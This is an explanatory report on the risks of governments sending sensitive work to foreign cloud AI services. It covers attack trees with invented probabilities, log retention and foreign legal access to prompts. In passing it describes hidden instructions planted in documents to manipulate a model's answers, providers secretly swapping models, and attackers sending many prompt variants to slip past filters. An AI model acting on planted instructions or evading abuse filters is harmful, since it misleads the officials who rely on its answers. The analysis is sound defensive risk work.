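# Depending on foreign cloud AI services: attack trees for data leakage, tampering, loss of service and loss of national capability

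## What happens when sensitive work is sent to a foreign AI service

A cloud AI service runs a trained model on its operator's computers and returns answers over the internet. Running a trained model is called inference, while producing one is called training. The main attraction is that customers need no AI chips and few specialists. Hospitals use such services to summarise patient records, banks to review transactions, ministries to draft and translate, and armed forces to sort intelligence. Outside the United States and China, the service usually comes from a foreign provider, meaning a company subject to another state's law, wherever its servers are. That other state is called the host state, and a state whose institutions rely on foreign providers is called a dependent state.

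Most of the world is in that position, because two countries have most of the computing power. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, puts 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 alone as 78%. China has 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker types. Its share is also less certain, because smuggled chips don't appear in customs records. Epoch's median guess is that they made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

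AI computing power can also be measured by who owns it. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at roughly a quarter of the world total. A data centre that Microsoft runs in France counts towards France by location but towards an American company by ownership.

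A rounder figure, 90% in the two countries together, is cited more widely. It appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) repeats it. The figure comes from Epoch's June 2025 data on clusters of AI chips, so the October 2026 estimate is better to use.

Models are even more concentrated. CNAS found that American and Chinese companies had developed virtually all of the top-ranked models on a public leaderboard in July 2026. The gap between the two countries is small. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with a score of 1,503, while a model from China's ByteDance scored 1,464. A ministry in another country that wants the strongest model can therefore choose between host states, but it has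 hardly any chance of finding a comparable domestic model.

### The path of one request

For example, an official at a health ministry might want a summary of forty case files from a hospital outbreak. The official attaches the files and types one sentence. The application, which may be a chat window or part of the ministry's own software, combines these with the earlier conversation, standing instructions from its developer and perhaps some records from a ministry database to form the prompt. The risk depends on everything in the prompt, which is usually far longer than what the official typed. The ministry's last chance to remove names or decide to send nothing is before the application sends the prompt.

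The ministry's computer encrypts the prompt and sends it. Network operators along the route can see each packet's destination, size and timing. They cannot read the content, although the size and timing can reveal something about it (a side channel). They can also block the traffic, but if they alter it, the receiving computer will detect the change.

Encryption "in transit and at rest" protects a prompt while it travels to the provider and while it is stored, but not while the AI model processes it. To process the prompt, the provider's software decrypts it, cuts the text into short pieces and turns each piece into a number. Accelerator chips, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, combine those numbers with the model's parameters and produce the answer piece by piece. On an ordinary service, these chips work on unencrypted values that can easily be converted back into the official's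 text, so whoever controls the server can read the case files. Some services offer confidential computing, which runs the software in a hardware-protected area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading the data.

Automatic filters check the prompt and the answer for forbidden uses, such as weapons development, before, during or after this computation. A filter may block the request, and the provider may pass flagged conversations to human reviewers. Outbreak files are hard to classify because a question about how a pathogen spreads looks much the same whether it comes from a ministry or from someone planning harm.

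The provider may also log the exchange for billing, fixing faults or investigating abuse. The service and the contract determine how much of the prompt is logged, how long it is kept and who may read it. The log can matter more for secrecy than the computation, because the chips process a prompt in seconds or minutes, but if the log is kept for a month, a court, an employee or an intruder has that long to obtain it.

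The software around the model needs as much attention as the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, counts the user interface, the databases and the modules that process input and output as parts of the system, each with its own weaknesses. One of its examples is ChatGPT, where a fault in open-source software exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details without any attack on the model.

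Finally, the provider encrypts the answer and sends it back. The ministry receives only text and has no ordinary way to check which model wrote it, what hidden instructions the model had, or whether anyone changed the answer before it left the provider.

| Step | Who can see the content | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt | The ministry; often the application's maker | The ministry; the application's maker | The ministry; the application's maker |
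| Sending it | Nobody on the route, apart from size, timing and addresses | Nobody on the route without detection | Network operators and the states that control them |
| Decrypting it | The provider; often the cloud platform it rents | The same companies | The same companies, on their own decision or under a host state's order |
| Computing the answer | Whoever controls the server | The provider, by swapping the model or adding instructions | The provider, the cloud platform, the data centre's operator |
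| Screening | The provider's filters; sometimes human reviewers | The provider, by putting a refusal in place of the answer | The provider |
| Logging | Staff with access; the host state by legal order; an intruder | Staff or intruders with the right permissions | The provider; the ministry, if its contract allows it to refuse logging |
| Returning the answer | The provider; the application's maker; the ministry | The provider; the application's maker | The provider, network operators, the application's maker |

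### Layers of dependence

The "provider" in the table may be several companies. For example, a local firm may make the application and an American developer the model, while a second American company runs the cloud platform (the software that shares out computing power and storage among customers), a national telecoms operator owns the data centre, and Nvidia designed the chips. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) use a longer list that starts with minerals and energy, and conclude that almost no country could control all of it. Five layers are enough to follow a request: chips, data centre, cloud platform, model and application.

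Suppliers differ in how quickly they can do damage. A chip designer or its government can withhold the next delivery, but chips already installed normally keep working. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia chips, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. The cloud platform is a more immediate risk because its operator can suspend an account at once and, unless special protections are in place, access the data in it. A model developer can change or retire a model that it serves itself. The application's maker may see the entire prompt before anyone else does.

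Most national AI projects replace some of these layers but not all. Of the national infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index, more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. This is right about dependence but slightly understates the benefit of a national data centre. A company that sold the chips does not ordinarily receive the prompts and cannot ordinarily end the service overnight. A ministry that leaves a foreign cloud and runs foreign chips in its own building is therefore less exposed to leaks and sudden loss of service, unless someone tampered with the hardware or its software.

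### Three senses of "foreign"

An AI service can be foreign because its servers are abroad, because a foreign company operates them, or because the operator is subject to foreign law. Buyers often ask only where the servers are, but a service hosted in a domestic data centre may still have a foreign operator or one subject to foreign law.

A French Senate inquiry into public procurement called two Microsoft managers to a hearing on 10 June 2025, according to the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025). They were asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and municipal administrations, as heise online's *Not sovereign* recounted. Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, conceded under oath that the company could not guarantee the data's protection from American agencies, PPC Land reported. The servers were in the European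 Union, but the Cloud Act, a US law of March 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data is abroad. Microsoft admitted that it cannot oppose such an injunction for data in France, ActuIA reported. The company added that it resists unfounded requests and that no European company had been affected in recent years.

The big American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their services. In the simplest version, the American company still runs everything but adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have also promised to fight any order to suspend service in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues take those promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies. In another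 version, a local company operates the cloud, which changes the second sense of "foreign". Whether it also changes the third depends on who can still compel whom.

France's national health data platform went further. It chose Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2019 without a competitive tender, and the French data protection authority then declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of the reach of American law, according to PYMNTS, which drew on Reuters. The platform, called the Health Data Hub (2026), says it is leaving Azure during 2026 for protection from extraterritorial legislation. Its new host, the French company Scaleway, should have the platform running between late 2026 and early 2027. The move makes the cloud layer French in all three senses, but it does not settle whose AI models will analyse the records or whose chips those models will run on.

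The same three questions apply to a Chinese provider with servers in Frankfurt and to a domestic start-up that rents an American model on an American cloud.

### Who might do harm, and what harm

The host state has the most options. It may want the content of prompts as intelligence, or it may want leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski describe these options with two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a network can watch the traffic (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). The United States used the chokepoint effect in June 2026, when an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. China could likewise restrict its companies' future models. For military work, Tanner and colleagues add the fear that a foreign party could remotely interfere with the analysis itself.

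The provider mostly wants revenue. It may also want customers' data to improve its models, freedom to change or drop products, and customers who find it hard to leave. Concern for its reputation restrains it, since a company caught reading a ministry's files would lose other ministries as customers. That concern restrains a rogue employee much less. Such an employee may act for money, out of a grievance or for an intelligence service, and is already inside the provider's defences.

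Among outside attackers, criminals look for data they can sell or a service they can hold to ransom. Foreign intelligence services want what the host state wants but can't use a legal order to get it, so they break in. Other customers are a less obvious threat. Cloud services run many customers' work on the same machines, so a hostile customer may try to pick up traces of another customer's work or use up the capacity that customer needs.

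Using a domestic provider removes only the foreign host state from this list of adversaries. It may also add the customer's own government, which has authority over a domestic provider and from which a hospital or newspaper can have reasons to keep its prompts.

These parties can cause five harms. The first is data leakage during use, when someone reads the outbreak files or infers what is in them. The second is tampering with the model or the software around it, so that the system behaves differently from the one the ministry tested. The third is manipulated answers, for instance because someone hid instructions in one of the forty case files. The fourth is loss of the service, perhaps in the middle of the outbreak. Security engineers commonly sort threats by confidentiality, integrity and availability, as Moia and colleagues do. These first four harms fit that scheme, with tampering and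 manipulated answers both under integrity.

The fifth harm, loss of national capability, is different because it requires no adversary and can occur even if every request is handled correctly. Over some years, the dependent state may lose the people, institutions and practice it needs to do the work itself, until the ministry can no longer tell a good summary from a bad one or manage without the service.

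## How an attack tree organises these risks

An attack tree is a diagram that shows which events can cause harm on their own and which do so only in combination. For example, the contents of the ministry's outbreak files can leak if an intruder copies the files, if the host state orders the provider to hand over its logs, or if someone on the network guesses the topic from the size and timing of the packets. Copying the files is enough by itself, but the order works only if the provider still has the logs.

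The root of an attack tree, at the top of the diagram, is the harm. The analyst breaks it down into the events that would cause it, then breaks those down in turn, stopping at events that need no further breakdown, which are the leaves. An OR node needs only one of the events directly below it to happen, while an AND node needs all of them.

Safety engineers were already drawing such diagrams, called fault trees, for equipment failures. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the security version to a 1991 paper by Weiss and counts more than thirty variants since. The British government's digital service (GDS), in its *Threat modelling* guidance, recommends attack-tree workshops to teams that run public services, preferably while they are still designing the service.

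### From a safe to a formal definition

The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) with a tree for opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange beforehand for someone to install the safe badly. These are alternatives, so they sit under an OR node. Eavesdropping, one way to learn the combination, is an AND node because the burglar has to both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. Schneier marked every leaf as possible or impossible and worked upwards. Only two attacks were possible in his example, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, and spending money on a better lock would not have prevented either.

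Schneier then put prices on the leaves. The cheapest attack that needed no special equipment was a bribe, at $20,000. He supposed that higher pay for the person who knew the combination would raise the price of a bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe would then rise only to $60,000, because the burglar would switch to hiring thugs and making threats.

According to Mantel and Probst (2019), Schneier did not formally define what a tree means, and researchers criticised the ambiguity. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines an attack as a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all its attacks. The grouping of the branches and the order of events do not affect this meaning. Two analysts could therefore draw very different trees for the ministry, and the trees would mean the same thing if they contained the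 same set of attacks.

An analyst can also use the definition to test whether a quantity may be calculated node by node, from the leaves up. The result must be the same for the tree as drawn and for the flat list of its attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that it is the same if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. The attacker's cost meets this condition.

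The cost of defending against every attack can come out differently when it is calculated from a flat list of attacks instead of the tree. Suppose that three different events can interrupt a service, and that each does harm only if the ministry has no fallback, meaning a second system, tested in advance, that can take over. Preventing each event would cost €6 million, and a fallback would cost €5 million. In the tree, the ministry can either prevent all three events for €18 million or buy the fallback, so the lowest cost is €5 million. In the flat list, the fallback is the cheapest defence against each of the three attacks, and the total comes to €15 million because the same fallback is counted three times. A risk register with one threat per row and a total budget at the bottom can easily contain the same error.

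Schneier's trees have no separate nodes for defences. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds them. Any node can have a countermeasure below it, any countermeasure can have an attack below it, and so on. In the paper's example, a data centre controls access with passwords. Attackers guess dictionary words, so the centre requires strong passwords, and employees then write these down or reuse them on weaker systems. Countermeasures also change the cost of an attack. An attack with two steps that cost 5 and 7 costs 12 in total. Adding a countermeasure that the attacker can overcome for 6 raises the total to 18, and adding one that the attacker cannot overcome makes it infinite. In the ministry's case, deleting logs is a countermeasure to a data order, and the host state might respond with an order to start keeping them.

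### The rules of calculation

For independent leaves, meaning leaves whose occurrence does not change the chance of the others, the rules are short.

| Node | Probability | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| AND | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ |
| OR | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ |

In the OR rule for probabilities, each event has probability 1 − p of not occurring. Multiplying these values gives the chance that none of the events occurs, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. Adding the probabilities instead would count a year with two events twice. The cost rules assume that an attacker must complete every step under an AND node and picks the cheapest option under an OR node.

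The events under an AND node do not have to be independent. Multiplying two probabilities gives the correct result if the second is the probability of the second event given that the first has happened. For a data order, the analyst therefore estimates how likely the provider is to hold the files when the order arrives. The OR rule also works without independence if the second number is the probability of the second event given that the first has not happened.

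### The ministry's tree

The tree below covers one year of the health ministry's use of a foreign provider. Its probabilities are invented to show how the method works.

- **At least one of the four harms (OR): 16.0%**
  - **Data leakage, or disclosure (OR): 6.9%**
    - Legal access (AND): 4.0%
      - The host state orders the provider to hand over data: 0.05
      - The provider has retained the data: 0.8
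    - An intruder or employee takes the data from the provider: 0.02
    - Traffic analysis (AND): 1.0%
      - Someone observes the encrypted traffic and infers its topic: 0.1
      - The topic alone is enough to do harm: 0.1
  - **Tampering (AND): 1.0%**
    - Someone alters the model or the software around it: 0.02
    - The ministry does not detect the change: 0.5
  - **Loss of service (AND): 7.0%**
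    - The service stops (OR): 7.8%
      - The host state orders the provider to stop: 0.05
      - The provider decides to stop: 0.02
      - A long outage occurs: 0.01
    - The ministry has no working fallback: 0.9
  - **Manipulated answers (AND): 2.0%**
    - Someone manipulates an answer that matters: 0.1
    - The ministry's reviewer accepts it: 0.2

For data leakage, the probability is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99), or 6.9%. For loss of service, the chance of a stop is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99), or 7.8%, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 7.0%. The probability at the root is 1 − (0.931 × 0.99 × 0.930 × 0.98), or 16.0%. If every year were like this one and independent of the others, the probability of at least one harm during a five-year contract would be 58%.

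Several of the leaves, "no working fallback", "does not detect" and "reviewer accepts it", are failed defences. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues would draw a countermeasure at each of these points. Writing the failures as leaves keeps the arithmetic simple and shows what the ministry itself can change. It has little influence over the host state's orders, but it can buy a fallback or train its reviewers.

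In Mauw and Oostdijk's sense, the tree contains eight attacks. The most likely, at 4.5%, is a stop order when the ministry has no fallback. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) distinguishes the probability of the most likely attack from the probability that at least one attack succeeds, which here is 16.0%. A ministry that plans only for the most likely attack would therefore ignore most of its risk.

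The tree can also show that a popular remedy addresses the wrong weakness. Schneier applied his method to PGP, an email encryption program whose users argued about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. Key length hardly mattered, because an attacker could far more easily record the victim's keystrokes. Likewise, a longer encryption key on the ministry's connection would leave the 4.0% for legal access and the 2% for a breach unchanged, because the provider decrypts the prompt.

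The 16.0% measures frequency but not severity. A year in which a stranger learns that the ministry is asking about measles counts the same as a year in which the service disappears during an outbreak. To compare their severity, the ministry would have to attach a damage figure to each branch.

### When one cause sets off several leaves

The invented tree treats the data order and the stop order as unrelated. If each has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and they are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. However, a political rupture between the two states could cause both. If such a rupture is the only cause of either order and always causes both, the chance of both is 5%, twenty times as high.

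General limits on such joint probabilities appear in an unrelated field. Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution*, studied systems that protect a secret key with two different technologies at once. For any two events, the joint probability can be as high as the smaller of the two individual probabilities, and for rare events it can be as low as zero. If a shared cause has probability c, and the events also happen independently for their own reasons with probabilities a and b, the joint probability is

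c + (1 − c) × a × b.

Even a partial link has a large effect. If ruptures account for only half of each order's 5% probability, the joint probability is about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent orders.

If one rupture always causes both orders, the probability at the ministry's root falls from 16.0% to 12.9%, because more of the bad events happen in the same years and an OR node counts each bad year once. But the chance of a leak and a loss of service in the same year rises from 0.5% to 3.7%. The ministry has fewer bad years, but they are much worse, and someone who looks only at the root would mistake this for an improvement.

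Under an AND node, a shared cause is harmful because it defeats backups. Suppose that the ministry contracts with two providers from the same host state. Each year, each provider has a 2% chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 5% chance of a government order that stops both. Each provider is then unavailable in 6.9% of years. The formula shows that the ministry would lose both in 5.0% of years, whereas multiplying 6.9% by itself, which ignores the shared cause, gives only 0.5%. The second contract therefore reduces the risk by little more than a quarter. Alotaibi and colleagues show more generally that if the shared cause is at least as likely as the first system's own failures, a second system can at best halve the risk.

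*Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2018, warns that analysts who neglect dependencies between components may underestimate the risk. It also rejects an argument nuclear plant operators often make, that a successful test of the backup shows it is safe from whatever disabled the main system. Similarly, a ministry that switches to its second provider in a drill shows that the switch works on an ordinary day, but not that the second provider would still be available after a rupture.

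The analyst can correct the calculation by giving the shared cause its own leaf and calculating the tree twice. The first pass assumes that the rupture has happened, so both orders are certain, and the second that it has not, so both are impossible. Weighting the two results by 5% and 95% gives the 12.9% above. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) states that the remaining probabilities in a fault tree are independent again once the analyst has fixed the state of every shared component.

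The number of passes multiplies when many leaves are shared. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use an example to show why a single node-by-node calculation from the leaves up cannot replace them. An attacker must achieve both "a or b" and "b or c", where a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. The node-by-node calculation picks b twice and gives a total of 4, although the attacker pays for b only once and spends 2. Their solution converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a compact chart that takes each leaf in turn and branches on whether it has happened. The chart grows exponentially in the worst case, but this is not a problem for a tree the size of the ministry's.

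Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, support treating external shocks separately. They examined US records of nuclear plant components that failed together. For failures due to extreme environmental stress, such as debris in a cooling-water intake, the parameter for both components in a pair failing together was about ten times the average for all causes. They recommend modelling the shock as an event that starts a sequence and the failures as its consequences, instead of spreading a general allowance for such failures over all components. A political rupture fits that description well because it happens on a particular date and affects every provider under the same law.

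One attack can also make another less likely. Alotaibi and colleagues note that an attacker with a fixed budget may attack one layer or the other but rarely both. An intelligence service with one team might either break into the provider or watch the traffic. If the provider improves its defences, the team turns to the traffic, and the probability on that leaf goes up. The cost rules capture this switch, as in Schneier's burglar example, but fixed probabilities do not. The ministry therefore has to re-estimate the neighbouring leaves after every new defence.

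### Lawful acts, accidents and guessed numbers

A data order differs from a usual attack because the host state acts under its own law and the provider obeys it. Neither has to fear prosecution, and the order costs the state little more than some hours of lawyers' work. An attack tree can record this difference, since Schneier listed "legal versus illegal" among the values that a node can carry. He also advised analysts to match the tree to the attacker. Someone worried about bored graduate students, for example, can usually ignore bribery and blackmail. The lawful leaves are cheap for a host state but unavailable to a rival state's intelligence service, whose cheapest route may be a break-in. The ministry should therefore repeat the cost calculation for each adversary.

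The greater danger is that a security team trained to look for intruders will leave lawful acts out of the tree altogether. Omitting a leaf from an OR node has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and the finished diagram doesn't show that anything is missing. Schneier advised giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this for months if necessary. A ministry should have a lawyer who knows the host state's law among its reviewers.

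A long outage can happen by accident, with no attacker and therefore no attacker's cost. If the analyst enters zero, the OR rule carries that zero up the tree and the whole branch appears to cost nothing to attack. The leaf has to be left out of the cost calculation but kept in the probability calculation. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) uses attack-fault trees, which combine deliberate attacks and technical failures in one diagram. Its example is an attacker who floods a drone with data packets until it crashes into a person. The provider's decision to stop falls between attack and accident because it is deliberate but usually not meant to harm the ministry.

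The most serious weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. Even nuclear engineers, who have decades of failure records, often cannot determine theirs precisely, and no comparable record exists for governments that cut off AI services. Wishart and colleagues reviewed a nuclear dataset in which about a quarter of the values had an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the upper plausible value was more than twenty times the middle one. They would treat such values as undetermined and use structured expert judgement where an analyst still needs a number.

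Some analysts convert verbal ratings into probabilities. *strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating software security, assigns 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to a low, moderate or high likelihood that an attack step succeeds. That scale may be adequate for comparing attacks on one system, but a ministry should not use it to estimate the probability of an event in a given year. Six leaves in the ministry's tree have probabilities between 1% and 5%. If an official rated all six "low" and entered 0.1 for each, the probability at the root would rise from 16.0% to 42.3% without any new information.

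A sounder approach is to vary the guesses and see which ones matter. If someone tampers with the model in 10% of years instead of 2%, the root rises from 16.0% to 19.4%. The two government orders have far more influence. Raising both from 1% to 20% increases the root from 9.9% to 36.9%, still treating them as independent. The ministry would therefore learn more from studying the host state's past conduct than from refining its estimate of tampering. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer describe more formal methods, including fuzzy numbers, which replace a single value with a graded range, and Bayesian networks, which let the analyst state how one event changes the chance of another. A Bayesian network suits the political rupture well, but it requires more guessed numbers than the tree.

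The tree is more useful for comparisons than for forecasts, so the ministry should not read 16.0% as a forecast. It can use the tree to judge, for example, whether a fallback would reduce the risk more than stricter rules on logs. Many such answers stay the same across a wide range of guesses. The ministry can also use the same tree for an American, a Chinese and a domestic provider by changing the numbers on the leaves.

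### What a checklist finds and a tree combines

STRIDE is a common alternative that Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. It is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An analyst considers which of the six could happen in each part of a system.

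Three of the six correspond roughly to the ministry's branches, with tampering covering both altered software and manipulated answers. The other three suggest leaves the ministry might have missed. A provider could pass off a cheaper model as the one the ministry tested, which is spoofing. It could change the model's hidden instructions and later deny it, and the ministry might have no record to prove otherwise. A model with access to a ministry database could retrieve records that the official who asked has no right to see.

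STRIDE is therefore good at finding leaves, but it doesn't show how they combine. A stop order would appear under denial of service. The missing fallback might not appear, because it is not a threat, even though in the ministry's tree it determines whether a stop does any harm. The severity levels in Moia and colleagues' review of attacks on language-model systems have the same limitation, because they are assigned to individual threats. STRIDE and attack trees work well together. *strideSEA*, for example, sorts attack scenarios by STRIDE category and then builds attack trees to calculate how likely the attacks are to succeed.

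### Why national capability is not a fifth branch

The ministry's tree has branches for four of the five harms a foreign AI service can cause. It omits loss of national capability. Each leaf in the tree is an event that either happens in a given year or does not, but capability declines gradually, so a yearly probability of losing it would mean little. The decline can also reinforce itself, because a ministry with fewer skilled staff relies more on the service and then loses more skill. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition of an attack tree does not allow such loops.

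It makes more sense to treat capability as a slow variable that changes the numbers on other leaves. Nuclear engineers similarly distinguish a trigger from an earlier conditioning event. Wishart and colleagues illustrate this with a pump that failed in a humid room. The trigger was a steam leak. The conditioning event was that maintenance staff had failed to seal the pump's control cabinet, which did no harm until the steam arrived. Likewise, a ministry that has lost its specialists may notice nothing until the service stops or someone manipulates an answer.

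Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten years of reliance raise the probabilities of three leaves. The chance that the ministry has no working fallback rises from 0.9 to 1, the chance that it misses tampering from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that a reviewer accepts a manipulated answer from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability at the root then rises from 16.0% to 19.8%, although the host state, the provider and the intruders behave as before. The damage from each event probably grows too, because people who have not done the work by hand for ten years will need longer to resume it. The ministry could track this decline by measuring the three leaves every year, for instance by giving its reviewers summaries with planted errors and counting how many they catch.

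## Access to prompts and logs by governments, providers and intruders

As in the ministry's attack tree, an order for stored data can only produce what the provider has kept, and an intruder who gets into the provider's storage is limited to the same data. A customer therefore needs to know how long the provider keeps prompts before considering questions of foreign law.

Debates about foreign clouds tend to treat three claims as one: that someone has obtained customers' data, that a law would let a state obtain it, and that the state therefore does. The laws are public and fairly clear. Known cases of access are few, and hardly any involve a state reading what a customer sent to an AI model. Claims of access beyond these cases may be correct, but they are inferred from the laws rather than from evidence of access.

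### What a provider keeps and why

Engineers use logs to find faults, and the provider may train later models on the conversations if the customer agrees. For the most capable models, however, providers now keep prompts mainly to look for abuse.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention rule for its strongest class of models, which includes the publicly available Claude Fable. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that examines each request and then discards it cannot connect them. Anthropic cites state espionage and data extortion as larger patterns of this kind.

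The rule removed an option that cautious customers had relied on, the zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers once it has replied. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out in June that the new rule overrode such agreements and allowed no opt-out. Customers objected, and less than three months later Anthropic partly relaxed the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, retention for at least 30 days remains the default for every Fable model, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Customers that Anthropic considers eligible can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications, but they are then supposed to move to a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud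 storage they control. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary arrangement, and its live filters still check all traffic while it lasts.

Data retention periods differ a good deal even within one company. The table combines the rules for Fable with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and its page on consumer accounts.

| Use of Claude | Normal retention | Exceptions |
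|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years without identifying details, if the user allows training |
| Business access to other models | Up to 30 days | None under a zero-retention agreement; longer to enforce usage rules or obey the law |
| Fable models | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers; longer after a safety flag or under a legal duty |

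The ministry may therefore have to choose between the strongest model with a month of logs and an older one with none.

Anthropic says that, by default, none of its employees can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for instance when an automatic system flags possible harm, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. If the company's account is accurate, an employee browsing at random poses little risk to the ministry. The flags are a bigger problem, because filters struggle to classify outbreak files. These files are therefore more likely than most of the ministry's documents to reach a human reviewer and to stay in storage after the 30 days.

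A court can also override a provider's promise to delete logs. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case in which *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence of how the model used their articles. It covered consumer accounts and ordinary business access through OpenAI's programming interface, but not the Enterprise and Education versions of ChatGPT or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected and lost in June. It no longer had to preserve new logs after 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. A chat that a user deleted in mid-May, which OpenAI would normally have erased by mid-June, was therefore still stored in the autumn.

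In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The demand came from a party to a commercial dispute, not a government, and the users whose conversations were at stake were not parties to the case. Removing names would give the ministry little protection, because a summary of forty linked cases can reveal an outbreak without naming any patients.

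### The CLOUD Act: control, not location

American investigators can use the CLOUD Act to obtain stored data for a criminal case. According to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, they need a warrant to obtain the content of communications. A judge must find reasonable grounds to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. A provider served with the warrant must produce the data in its possession, custody or control, whether inside or outside the United States.

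If an American company can retrieve a file from its data centre near Paris, the file is under the company's "control" and within reach of the warrant. Richard adds that the Act covers foreign subsidiaries of American companies and non-American companies with American customers. A European provider that expands into the United States could therefore take on some of the exposure its customers hoped to avoid.

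The provider can fight the warrant in court. The Act gives it an explicit right to object on grounds of foreign law only where the other state has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Elsewhere it must rely on comity, a court's practice of weighing another state's laws and interests before it enforces an order. But Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows recognition of a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A provider that loses in an American court may have to break either American or European law.

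Keeping data in the EU does not settle who can demand access to it, as Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 shows. Pierre Lagarde, the company's technical director for the public sector, told the senators that European customers' data had not left the EU since January 2025. Microsoft guaranteed this by contract for storage, transmission and processing. But when the senators asked Anton Carniaux for a guarantee against American access, he replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it," as PPC Land reported.

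Carniaux admitted in this exchange that a legal power exists. He did not admit to handing over data, though commentators often cite the exchange as if he had. His admission matters to a buyer who needs a guarantee, but it does not show how often anyone uses the power.

### Section 702: surveillance without a warrant for each target

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) serves intelligence agencies rather than prosecutors, and no judge considers the individual target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the results. A special court reviews these rules and can approve surveillance for up to a year. To obtain foreign intelligence, the government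 then directs communications companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad. A company can challenge a directive before the special court. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

An official working at a foreign ministry meets the tests of nationality and location. The legal definition of the companies covered includes providers of remote computing services, so it very likely includes American AI providers. However, no public document shows a directive for AI prompts, and the US government keeps such directives secret.

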